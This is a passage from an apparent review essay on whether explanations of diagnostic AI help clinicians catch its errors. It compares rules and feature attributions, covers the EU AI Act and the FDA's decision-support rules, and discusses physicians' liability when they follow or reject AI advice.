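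Radiologists who read the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues write that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions. Their figures don't support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the standard answer.

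| | Standard answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Followed advice: diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed advice: diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed advice: diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

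When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists caught the error about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (69.6%) and with the standard answer (69.4%). The reasoning had its clearest advantage when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong. Radiologists then accepted 94.0% of the diagnoses with the reasoning and 81.2% with the standard answer. This improved their accuracy, but it suggests that the reasoning made them readier to agree, even when it contained mistakes, rather than better at spotting errors.

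Only four of the 20 step-by-step answers gave a wrong diagnosis, so the 30.4% comes from 23 radiologists looking at four cases. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in different formats, so the three figures for wrong advice may not be based on the same patients. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase or decrease in how often radiologists caught errors.

The radiologists who read the reasoning also had better advice, because GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 in the standard format. Radiologists accepted right advice about nine times in ten, so one extra right diagnosis could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points. In the paper's sample case, a woman who had long been blind in one eye had a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. The step-by-step answer correctly identified melanoma of the eye, while the ranked list put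 metastatic carcinoma first and didn't include melanoma.

Spitzer and colleagues checked whether this difference in the advice explained their result. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, the advantage was no longer significant, and radiologists with the ranked list did about as well (95.8% against 94.0%). As they point out, this check leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference. The gain in accuracy is probably at least partly real, but it isn't evidence that radiologists caught more of GPT-4's errors.

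The claim does hold against the ranked list, where radiologists followed 80.0% of the diagnoses when the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. That can't be the whole reason, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. The ranking may also have mattered, because a list that puts carcinoma first and explains why the other four are less likely is still a recommendation, unlike the display Miller proposes.

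### Why the results differ

Clinicians with more expertise may be better at resisting wrong advice. Written explanations made the non-specialists in Kayser's study and the lay people in Xu's more likely to accept errors, whereas the radiologists in Spitzer's study rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses with or without step-by-step reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues found a similar difference between experienced and inexperienced readers when an AI was wrong. But expertise may help clinicians judge the advice without helping them use the explanation. The 92 radiologists who read mammograms were specialists, but heatmaps didn't reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions.

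Task difficulty limits what an experiment can detect. Wrong advice can't lower accuracy much on cases that nearly everyone would get wrong unaided, as with Xu's photographs, and explanations have few errors to prevent on cases that nearly everyone would get right. A useful test needs cases that clinicians can often diagnose correctly on their own but could plausibly get wrong after bad advice. Jabbour's cases, with a baseline accuracy of 73%, come much closer to this than Xu's, which is a good reason to give Jabbour's result more weight.

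The order of presentation could matter too. The neurosurgeons had already answered twice when they saw the heatmap, so it could only affect their final answer if they changed one they had just reconsidered. An explanation that arrives with the advice might have more influence, for better or worse. Xu and colleagues varied the order and found no difference in final accuracy. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. But each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 of the 153 physicians, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

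The content of the explanation may matter more than any of these. To reveal an error, an explanation has to include something the physician can check and that would look wrong if the diagnosis were wrong. Jabbour's heatmaps met the second condition, since a model with good grounds for diagnosing pneumonia would not have highlighted bone, but the clinicians had to work out for themselves what the highlighting meant. Spitzer's step-by-step reasoning met the first condition but not the second. In the sample case, most of the "key findings" that GPT-4 listed were already in the patient's description. A radiologist could confirm these, but they would have been just as true if GPT-4 had chosen the wrong cancer.

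Kayser's combined display came closer to meeting both conditions. The text named a finding and the heatmap showed where the model had located it, so participants could check that part of the X-ray for it. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, participants did better with the combination than with text alone, a heatmap alone or no explanation.

For the man with the cough, "fever, and haze in the right lower lung" would hardly help the physician catch an error, because he could have both even with heart failure. "No swelling of the ankles, and a heart of normal size" would be more useful. If he does have heart failure, at least one of those statements may well be false, and she can check his ankles in a few seconds. None of these experiments compared explanations with and without such statements.

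## Whether rules work better than feature attributions

A rule and a list of scores can describe the same prediction, but clinicians might catch more errors with one than with the other. Very few experiments have compared them. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 37 used attributions, and the reviewers classed only one as rule-based. Rules about pixels are hard to write, which explains part of this imbalance. But *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in 82 studies that used tables of patient data more often than images. Attributions appeared in 58 of these studies and rules in 10. Only four explicitly compared explanation methods, and none of the four included rules.

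### SHAP charts and small decision trees

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, came close to a direct test. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, reviewed COVID-19 patients' records and an AI's predictions of whether each patient needed to be admitted. Admission is a decision about care, so the results may not carry over to diagnosis. The clinicians saw two explanations of the same opaque model, a SHAP chart and the output of AraucanaXAI. AraucanaXAI generates artificial patients similar to the real one and trains a small decision tree to imitate the model on them. The patient's path through the tree can be read as an if-then rule. They also saw the output of a second, more readable model, which they found hard to understand.

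SHAP was the most popular format. Infectious-disease specialists preferred it in 72% of cases and emergency physicians in 44%, an average of 58%. Emergency physicians chose the trees in 36% of cases, and one liked them because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency physicians use.

Clinicians agreed with the AI in 86% of all cases, although Ud Din and colleagues report this figure inconsistently. The rate is worrying because the AI was wrong in half the cases. In 100 decisions, the clinicians accepted the AI's prediction 86 times. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones, so they caught at most 28% of the AI's errors.

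That may make the clinicians look worse than they were. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and interviews with two of the clinicians suggested that many of these patients were borderline. Nobody recorded what the clinicians would have decided without the AI.

The experiment can't show whether trees or SHAP charts helped more, because the clinicians gave only one answer per patient, after seeing every explanation. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that trees might reduce over-reliance by making people think harder. The two clinicians interviewed did spend longer on the trees, averaging over 30 seconds compared with 17 for the SHAP charts, but both still agreed with 90% of the predictions.

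### Trust and understanding

Clinicians also favoured attributions in a larger comparison, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026). Brown, Oguss and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five patients, the clinicians saw attributions, a counterfactual and a rule from a method called Anchors.

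Anchors looks for a rule, a short set of conditions that is enough to keep the prediction the same. In one example, the conditions were a lactate above 1.4, use of extra oxygen, more than 20 breaths a minute and a heart rate above 92. As long as those held, changing other findings was unlikely to move the patient out of the high-risk group. This is useful to someone who discovers a mistake in the chart, because correcting a finding outside the rule probably won't affect the prediction.

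All three formats increased clinicians' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it, with attributions increasing both the most. Nearly half of the clinicians preferred several formats together. But the researchers had picked patients whom the model rated as high risk, and an expert had confirmed the ratings looked right. The clinicians therefore had no obviously wrong advice to catch, and more trust counted as a good result.

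Attributions no longer have a clear lead when researchers test people's understanding instead of asking them about it. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 lay people predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. One group saw a decision tree, another saw a list of weights to multiply and add, and a third saw both. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

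People classifying mushrooms predicted the AI's answer 78.7% of the time with the tree visible and 65.6% with the weights visible. When the explanation was hidden, people classifying wines did better if they had learned from the weights (72.3%) than from the tree (63.9%). The type of data probably accounts for some of this, since the effects of the wine measurements were closer to additive. Memory also matters, because accuracy with trees fell by 11 to 15 points when the tree was hidden, while hiding the weights made no significant difference.

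A physician normally has the explanation in front of her, which favours the tree. But over months of use she also needs to remember how the system behaves, and the weights may be better for that. Participants also did better with weights when they had to change one measurement of a wine to reverse the AI's answer, succeeding 43.6% of the time compared with 26.8% with trees. A physician needs a similar skill to judge whether a doubtful temperature reading matters to the diagnosis.

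These figures make both displays look easier to read than they were, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a basic comprehension check. Someone who can predict an AI's answer also may not know when it is wrong. For example, a physician might correctly expect the system to diagnose pneumonia in every patient with haze and a fever, but not realize that one of them has heart failure instead.

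### Rules and examples in diabetes advice

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) did test what people do with wrong advice, but it compared rules with similar past cases instead of attributions. The participants were lay people who imagined having type 1 diabetes and chose an insulin dose with a computer's help. A typical rule-based explanation was that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 °C, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 °C. The alternative explanation described two past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which different advice had been correct.

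The first experiment, with 45 people, measured understanding. Those who had learned from rules were much better at naming the factor that decided the advice, but not significantly better at predicting the advice itself. They also rated their understanding more highly than people who had seen no explanation. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with how well people predicted the advice (r = −0.007).

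The second experiment, with 45 new participants, tested whether explanations persuaded people to follow the system's advice and whether they improved decisions. The system was right two thirds of the time, and participants learned during practice whether each decision was correct. They followed the advice more often when it came with rules or examples than when it came with no explanation. The evidence that rules had this effect was weak (p = 0.049, after the researchers excluded one participant who rarely followed the advice). Participants did not make significantly more correct decisions with either format. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected rules to be unpersuasive, because a rule only describes what the system does and gives no reason to believe it.

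The rules should have been especially helpful here, because the system's errors came from wrong thresholds. For instance, the correct dose was higher when the temperature exceeded 26 °C, but the system recommended a higher dose only above 31 °C. A participant who saw the system's threshold and had learned from practice that its advice failed at 28 °C could have worked out that the threshold was too high. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Physicians might also do better than these participants, since they already know many of the right thresholds.

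### The same wrong diagnosis in both formats

Suppose the system diagnoses the man with the cough using a three-line rule:

- if there is haze in a lower lung,
- and the temperature is above 38 °C,
- and the white cell count is above 11, then pneumonia.

A patient with heart failure has haze on his X-ray, a white cell count of 15, and a falsely high temperature reading of 38.1 °C. The system misdiagnoses him with pneumonia.

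The same prediction can be shown as Shapley values. Count "pneumonia" as 1 and any other answer as 0, and compare the man with a patient who meets none of the conditions. The prediction changes from 0 to 1 only when the last of the three conditions is added, and each condition comes last in a third of the possible orders. The screen would therefore show:

- haze in a lower lung: +0.33
- temperature 38.1 °C: +0.33
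- white cell count 15: +0.33
- swollen ankles: 0

Both displays are faithful. Suppose the physician retakes his temperature and gets 37.4 °C. With the rule, she can see at once that a condition has failed and that the system no longer has a basis for diagnosing pneumonia. With the scores, she would probably subtract 0.33 and conclude that two thirds of the support for pneumonia remains. But if she ran the system again, the prediction would be 0.

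The rule also gives the clinician a reason to retake the patient's temperature, because she can see that 38.1 °C is barely above the threshold. The feature attribution score would be +0.33 whether the temperature was 38.1 °C or 40 °C.

One advantage of the scores is that they can show which information the system didn't use. If it received the information about his ankles but didn't use it, the list shows a zero next to the best clue to heart failure. The rule just leaves out ankles, and a busy physician may not notice. The scores have this advantage only if the screen lists every input, and many displays show just the highest scores.

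| What is wrong | Three-line rule | List of scores |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature was misread | She can check it and see that the diagnosis depends on it | She can check it, but the scores understate how much depends on it |
| A finding barely passes the threshold | Visible | Hidden |
| The system ignored swollen ankles | Easy to miss | Visible, if the list is complete |
| The system relied on the portable machine's label | Visible as a condition | Visible as a score |
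| Every finding is correct, but the haze is fluid | Nothing looks wrong | Nothing looks wrong |

When a system makes its diagnosis by applying a short rule, showing clinicians that rule is probably better than showing them feature attributions. A rule fitted afterwards to imitate an opaque model loses much of this advantage, because the model might still diagnose pneumonia, for example, when the rule's condition is not met.

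### When there are too many rules

Few real systems use a single rule. *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results* (2018) describes software that explains predictions of type 2 diabetes. The software found rules for 87.4% of the patients whose diagnosis within a year the model had correctly predicted. For these patients, it found an average of 41.7 rules each, and many of the rules were redundant. If each rule had three conditions, a doctor would have about 125 conditions to check per patient.

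Some researchers have responded by adding attributions to rules, although rules are supposed to be readable on their own. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, note that clinical models can contain hundreds of rules. To score a finding, they measure how many more mistakes each rule would make without its condition on that finding, then combine the results across all the rules, giving more weight to more reliable rules. They also draw a graph that links findings used in the same rules, so a reader can see which findings work together, information that Shapley values lose.

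Umbrico and colleagues did something similar for their 301-rule model of arm swelling after radiotherapy. Their method gives a factor a high score if it appears in many of the rules that apply to the patient. They showed 30 people, including health professionals and AI specialists, the raw rules, a chart of the scores and a list of the scores. Participants rated the raw rules as less interpretable and less useful than either the chart or the list, and the AI specialists' ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other participants.

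The list is easier to read, but it leaves out what a doctor would need to check the prediction. In the published example, a patient has a 27% risk of arm swelling, and "never smoker" has a weight of 77%. The list doesn't show whether never smoking raised or lowered her risk. It also omits the thresholds, so a doctor can't tell whether a body mass index of 32.5 was just over the threshold or far above it. Participants only rated the displays, so the study doesn't show whether the missing information would matter in practice.

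Some of the cardiovascular staff interviewed by Haas and colleagues wanted the opposite change, with thresholds marked on the SHAP chart. A display that showed each finding's value, the threshold it crossed and its score might suit both groups. It would be easy to build for a model with a few rules but much harder for one with hundreds, where the same finding can have many thresholds.

### A trial that would answer the question

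The trial should use one model that researchers can describe exactly in both formats, such as a short list of rules with Shapley values calculated from it. Otherwise, one format might do better only because it describes the model more faithfully. Researchers would randomly assign each clinician to see the diagnosis alone, with the rules, with the Shapley values, or with both. Each clinician should keep the same format throughout, because someone who has seen the rules would still remember them when shown the Shapley values.

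Clinicians would record a diagnosis before and after seeing the advice, as Bergomi and colleagues recommend for future studies. The cases should be ones clinicians often get right unaided, and the wrong advice should include each kind of error in the table above. An average over all errors could hide that rules help with misread temperatures and scores help with ignored findings. The main results would be the error-catching rate and the share of correct advice that clinicians accept.

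Such a trial would need to be much larger than most of those described here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors clinicians catch, researchers would need about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If every clinician saw five wrong recommendations, that would take 78 clinicians per group, or about 110 if answers from the same clinician were modestly correlated (0.1). Four groups would need about 440 clinicians, and comparing different kinds of error would take more. Jabbour's experiment with biased models recruited 457 clinicians.

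## What the law counts as oversight, and who answers for an error

European and American lawmakers have assumed, without waiting for such a trial, that a clinician can check an AI's advice before acting on it. The EU requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. In the United States, developers can avoid device regulation for some software if clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations. Neither jurisdiction sets a minimum rate at which clinicians must catch the AI's errors.

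### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and placed its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which means that the person in charge of it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
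- remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system.

This list describes what people must be *able* to do. A developer could show that a physician can override a diagnosis of pneumonia with one click, even if physicians rarely do so when the diagnosis is wrong. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because flawed advice still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI.

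Article 14 doesn't explicitly require an explanation of each diagnosis. Article 13 comes closer by requiring a system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it unsafe and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of patients. They must describe features that help explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some systems may have none. Advocates of testing want hospitals to have much of this information.

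Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to depart from the software's diagnosis arguably lacks that authority.

Article 86 gives people affected by some AI-assisted decisions the right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But it applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Ordinary diagnosis isn't listed, so the man with the cough could not use Article 86 to find out why his X-ray led to a diagnosis of pneumonia. Annex III does include software that classifies emergency calls, so in the EU a caller whose cardiac arrest went unrecognized might have this right if the dispatcher had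 relied on a system like the Copenhagen one.

### Which diagnostic systems the Act covers, and when

Diagnostic software is usually high-risk because it is a medical device. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment under certain EU product laws, including the regulations on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics. Software intended to inform diagnosis nearly always needs this assessment, so the pneumonia system would be high-risk. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a medical device if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use, even if a physician types a case into it. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU who sell systems there, under a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

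None of these high-risk duties applies to diagnostic systems yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, developers of diagnostic software must comply with the device regulations, which require evidence of safety and performance.

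Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after August 2028. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system by then, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a pneumonia system in 2030 that wasn't designed to comply with Article 14. The exemption also gives developers a reason not to improve old systems.

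The July amendment also relaxed the duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to do what they could to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. They now have to help staff learn about it but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendment also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that developers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. The Commission may limit Articles 13 and 14 in this way, but not Article 26.

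In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's list of product laws. This would remove them from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later restored specific ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. In *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects lawmakers to settle the question mainly when they revise the device regulations. The European Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version of those revisions that largely keeps the Commission's original text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. If the change to the AI Act becomes law, Article 14 may never apply directly to the pneumonia system.

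### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

In 2016, the US Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the full text. Software must meet four criteria:

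1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to her.
4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

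The FDA recommends that developers meet the independent-review criterion by describing in plain language which inputs the software uses, how it produces recommendations, what data they developed it on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also display the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data.

In one FDA example, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure meets the criterion partly because it shows how the patient's details match the conditions in a treatment guideline, an explanation close to a rule trace. In another, software uses the radiologist's written findings and the patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but it fails the criterion because they didn't adequately disclose its inputs, gave too little detail about the data, and didn't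 show which variables had most influenced each recommendation.

A list of feature attributions could supply those variables. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test how well people can use their software, but the guidance sets no test of whether such a list is faithful to the model or helps clinicians catch errors.

Software that analyzes medical images, for example to find haze in a lung, is always a device, however well it explains its findings. Software that instead uses a radiologist's written note of "haze in the right lower lung" may be exempt, because the note counts as medical information. The FDA similarly treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information but hourly oxygen measurements as a pattern.

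Software for urgent decisions also fails the independent-review criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything. The FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias, by which it means both following bad advice and failing to act because no alert appeared, as with the breast-screening readers who missed cancers the AI hadn't marked. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may avoid regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours may not.

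The FDA issued its latest guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. One of its two main changes for diagnostic software concerns single recommendations. Previously, exempt software could offer only a list of options, according to the health-care law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for instance, may display one diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the software judges whether they are, and it may be wrong. A list that still included heart failure, for example, would at least remind the physician to consider it.

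The other change moved the restriction on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's approach to such software is otherwise the same, and that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the statute's requirements in other ways.

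Software that fails the criteria is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device and may review its safety and effectiveness before sale. American law therefore treats explanation partly as a substitute for regulatory review, because a developer may not have to show the FDA that its software works if clinicians can check the reasons behind its output.

### A heatmap tool and a rule-based tool

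Suppose an emergency department is considering two tools. One analyzes the X-ray and displays "pneumonia" with a Grad-CAM heatmap. The other applies the three-line rule from the previous section (haze, a temperature above 38 °C and a white cell count above 11) to the radiologist's written description, the patient's temperature and the white cell count.

| | Heatmap tool | Rule-based tool |
|---|---|---|
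| High-risk under the EU AI Act from August 2028 | Yes | Yes, if a program learned the rule from data; probably not, if a person wrote it |
| Exempt from US device regulation in a routine clinic | No | Possibly, if it also lists plausible alternatives |
| Exempt from US device regulation in an emergency department | No | Doubtful |

In the EU, the developer of the heatmap tool could present the heatmap as an interpretation tool under Article 14. But heatmaps did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour's study from biased advice. A regulator who took Article 14's words "correctly interpret" seriously might therefore want evidence that physicians can read the display. Technical standards may specify how much evidence is enough, and the EU postponed the rules partly because those standards were late.

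Whether the Act treats the rule-based tool as AI depends on where its rule came from. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, because those systems draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. MYCIN would probably count as AI under the guidelines, but a single hand-written rule probably would not. If a program learned the same three-line rule from patient records, the tool would probably count as AI, even though the physician would see the same screen. In both cases the software would remain a medical device.

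In the United States, the heatmap tool is a device because it analyzes an image. A perfectly faithful heatmap would not change that.

The rule-based tool avoids this problem because a radiologist has already interpreted the X-ray. It could also meet the independent-review criterion, since the physician can see the rule and compare it with the chart. But heart failure is not highly improbable in a breathless 70-year-old, so a tool that displays only "pneumonia" may fall outside the FDA's new leniency. The FDA's examples of potentially exempt software include a program that offers guideline-based tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms, but the agency regulates software that raises an alarm for sepsis. A pneumonia diagnosis falls between these two cases if a physician must accept or reject it within minutes, because of the urgency.

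### Can she answer for advice she couldn't question?

Device regulation doesn't settle whether it is fair to blame the physician. Philosophers commonly hold that a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have foreseen it and could have acted differently. Many defenders of explanations apply this to AI:

- A physician is answerable for following wrong advice only if she could have known it was wrong and could have acted on that knowledge.
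- Opaque advice prevents her from knowing.
- An explanation restores her ability to know.

If so, a hospital that wants to hold physicians responsible must give them explanations. Hildt similarly argues that people who use an opaque system lack the information to make a well-informed choice and can only decide whether to rely on it.

A physician who didn't know the diagnosis was wrong can still be at fault if she *should* have known, for instance by examining the man's ankles. But if she has only a few minutes and other patients are waiting, she may have no chance to examine him properly. In that situation, her ability to override the diagnosis means little, and some of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided how many patients she would see.

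The claim that opaque advice prevents her from knowing is too strong for most diagnoses. She needs to find out that the man doesn't have pneumonia, not how the software went wrong, and she might do that by examining his ankles or ordering a blood test or an ultrasound of his heart. Published accuracy figures for the X-ray machine would also give her a reason for doubt. The claim is more convincing when the system detects something no clinician can see, such as a faint pattern across thousands of genes, because she then has no reading of her own to compare with the result.

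Whether an explanation helps a physician understand a system depends on why she couldn't follow it. Hildt cites Jenna Burrell's three causes of opacity: a company keeps the workings secret, the reader lacks the technical knowledge, or the model is too complicated for anyone to follow. Explanation methods mostly address complexity. They do little for a physician who doesn't know what a SHAP value is, or a junior doctor who sees MYCIN's steroids rule and doesn't know the medical reason for it. Even if every rule is clear, a physician with a few minutes can't check 40 of them.

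Some explanations make errors harder to recognize. In Kayser's experiment, written explanations made doctors and medical students more likely to accept wrong findings. If a physician accepted a wrong finding this way, the hospital would have a record that she had seen the reasons and agreed with them. She would appear more responsible for the error than a colleague who had seen only the diagnosis "pneumonia", even though she had less chance of noticing it.

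The argument does hold for errors that an explanation exposes and that the physician has the time and training to recognize. If the screen gives the man's temperature as 39 °C, the chart in front of her says 36.8 °C, and she accepts the diagnosis anyway, she has little excuse. If every line of the explanation is correct but the haze is fluid, the explanation gives no further reason to blame her.

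### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people end up with blame they don't deserve. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, despite typically having had only limited control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

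One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it was closed. In the terms used for explanations, the light was plausible but not faithful, because it showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close. The operators made serious mistakes and took much of the blame, although other people had designed the control room that misled them.

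Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had less than five minutes to understand what was happening and recover the plane. Automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude, but much of the public discussion focused on their errors.

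A physician using diagnostic AI could be in a similar position. Her name is on the diagnosis, but the developer chose the training data, the hospital bought the system and decided how long she would have with each patient, and an engineer chose what the screen would display. Developers also have a legal reason to emphasize her role. Several of the FDA's examples of software that can avoid regulation describe output that a health professional will review, revise and finalize. A company can rely on her review to avoid regulation and later, if a patient is harmed, use the same review to argue that she caused the harm.

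The usual reply is that clinicians are already responsible for how they use tests they can't inspect. A physician who orders a troponin test, which detects heart damage, probably couldn't describe its chemistry in detail. She is still responsible for ordering it when appropriate and for noticing when the result doesn't fit the patient.

The troponin test is a good counterexample to the claim that responsibility always requires an explanation, but other safeguards have to take the explanation's place. The test has a known error rate, the laboratory has its own quality controls, and if a technician mixes up two samples, the laboratory is usually at fault. The physician answers only for her part. Hospitals could divide responsibility for AI in the same way, but many have not. AI is also harder to fit into this arrangement because it often supplies the diagnosis the physician is supposed to reach,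 such as pneumonia, rather than one finding for her to interpret, such as a troponin level.

### Malpractice rules and mock jurors

American malpractice law has no general exception for AI. A patient who sues must show that the physician failed to provide the care expected of a competent physician in the same circumstances, and that this failure caused an injury. Following an AI's advice is not a complete defence, and rejecting it is not automatically negligent. Guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards in 2024 also makes physicians responsible for how they respond to AI recommendations.

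*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) compares physicians' liability according to whether the AI's advice is correct, whether it matches standard care, and whether the physician follows it. It concludes that physicians are safest when they provide standard care. A physician who follows a correct but unusual recommendation causes no injury and so faces no liability, but she may be liable if the recommendation is wrong. The law therefore encourages her to use AI to confirm what she would have done anyway. That could change if using AI becomes part of the standard of care, because she might then have to justify ignoring it.

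Courts have decided few cases about diagnostic AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a description of a physician choosing a drug dose for a patient who was then harmed. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, they did not similarly favour a physician who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose. Participants seem to have counted both standard care and agreement with the AI in the physician's favour.

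Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues came closer to diagnosis in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. These are the percentages who sided with the patient:

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
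| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, but radiologist rejected the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right clearly hurt the radiologist, but making the same error as the AI did not help significantly compared with using no AI.

These results reflect hindsight. Suppose a radiologist correctly rejects 99 false alarms and wrongly rejects one real bleed. Only the missed bleed is likely to reach a jury, where the AI will look reliable and she will seem to have ignored it. If she knows this, she has a reason to accept findings she doubts, which could lead to unnecessary scans and treatment.

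This effect shrank when Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI's alarms were false. The share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain-bleed case, and by much less in the cancer case. A hospital that measures its system's false-alarm rate may therefore help its physicians in court as well as in their clinical work.

The participants read short descriptions and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case. Neither experiment tested whether an explanation changes the verdict. A sensible-looking heatmap might excuse a physician who followed wrong advice, while one that highlighted bone might count heavily against her. If she rejected correct advice, a strange heatmap could be her best defence.

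### Sharing liability with developers and hospitals

Developers will soon have greater liability in Europe. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to implement a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after that date. An injured patient can claim compensation from the developer of a defective system without proving negligence. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. They may also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal for separate rules on AI liability.

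A wrong diagnosis doesn't by itself prove that a system is defective. If the developer accurately states that the system is right 95% of the time, about 5 in every 100 patients will get a wrong diagnosis even when it works as promised. One of those patients could be seriously injured although the product had no defect and the physician acted reasonably.

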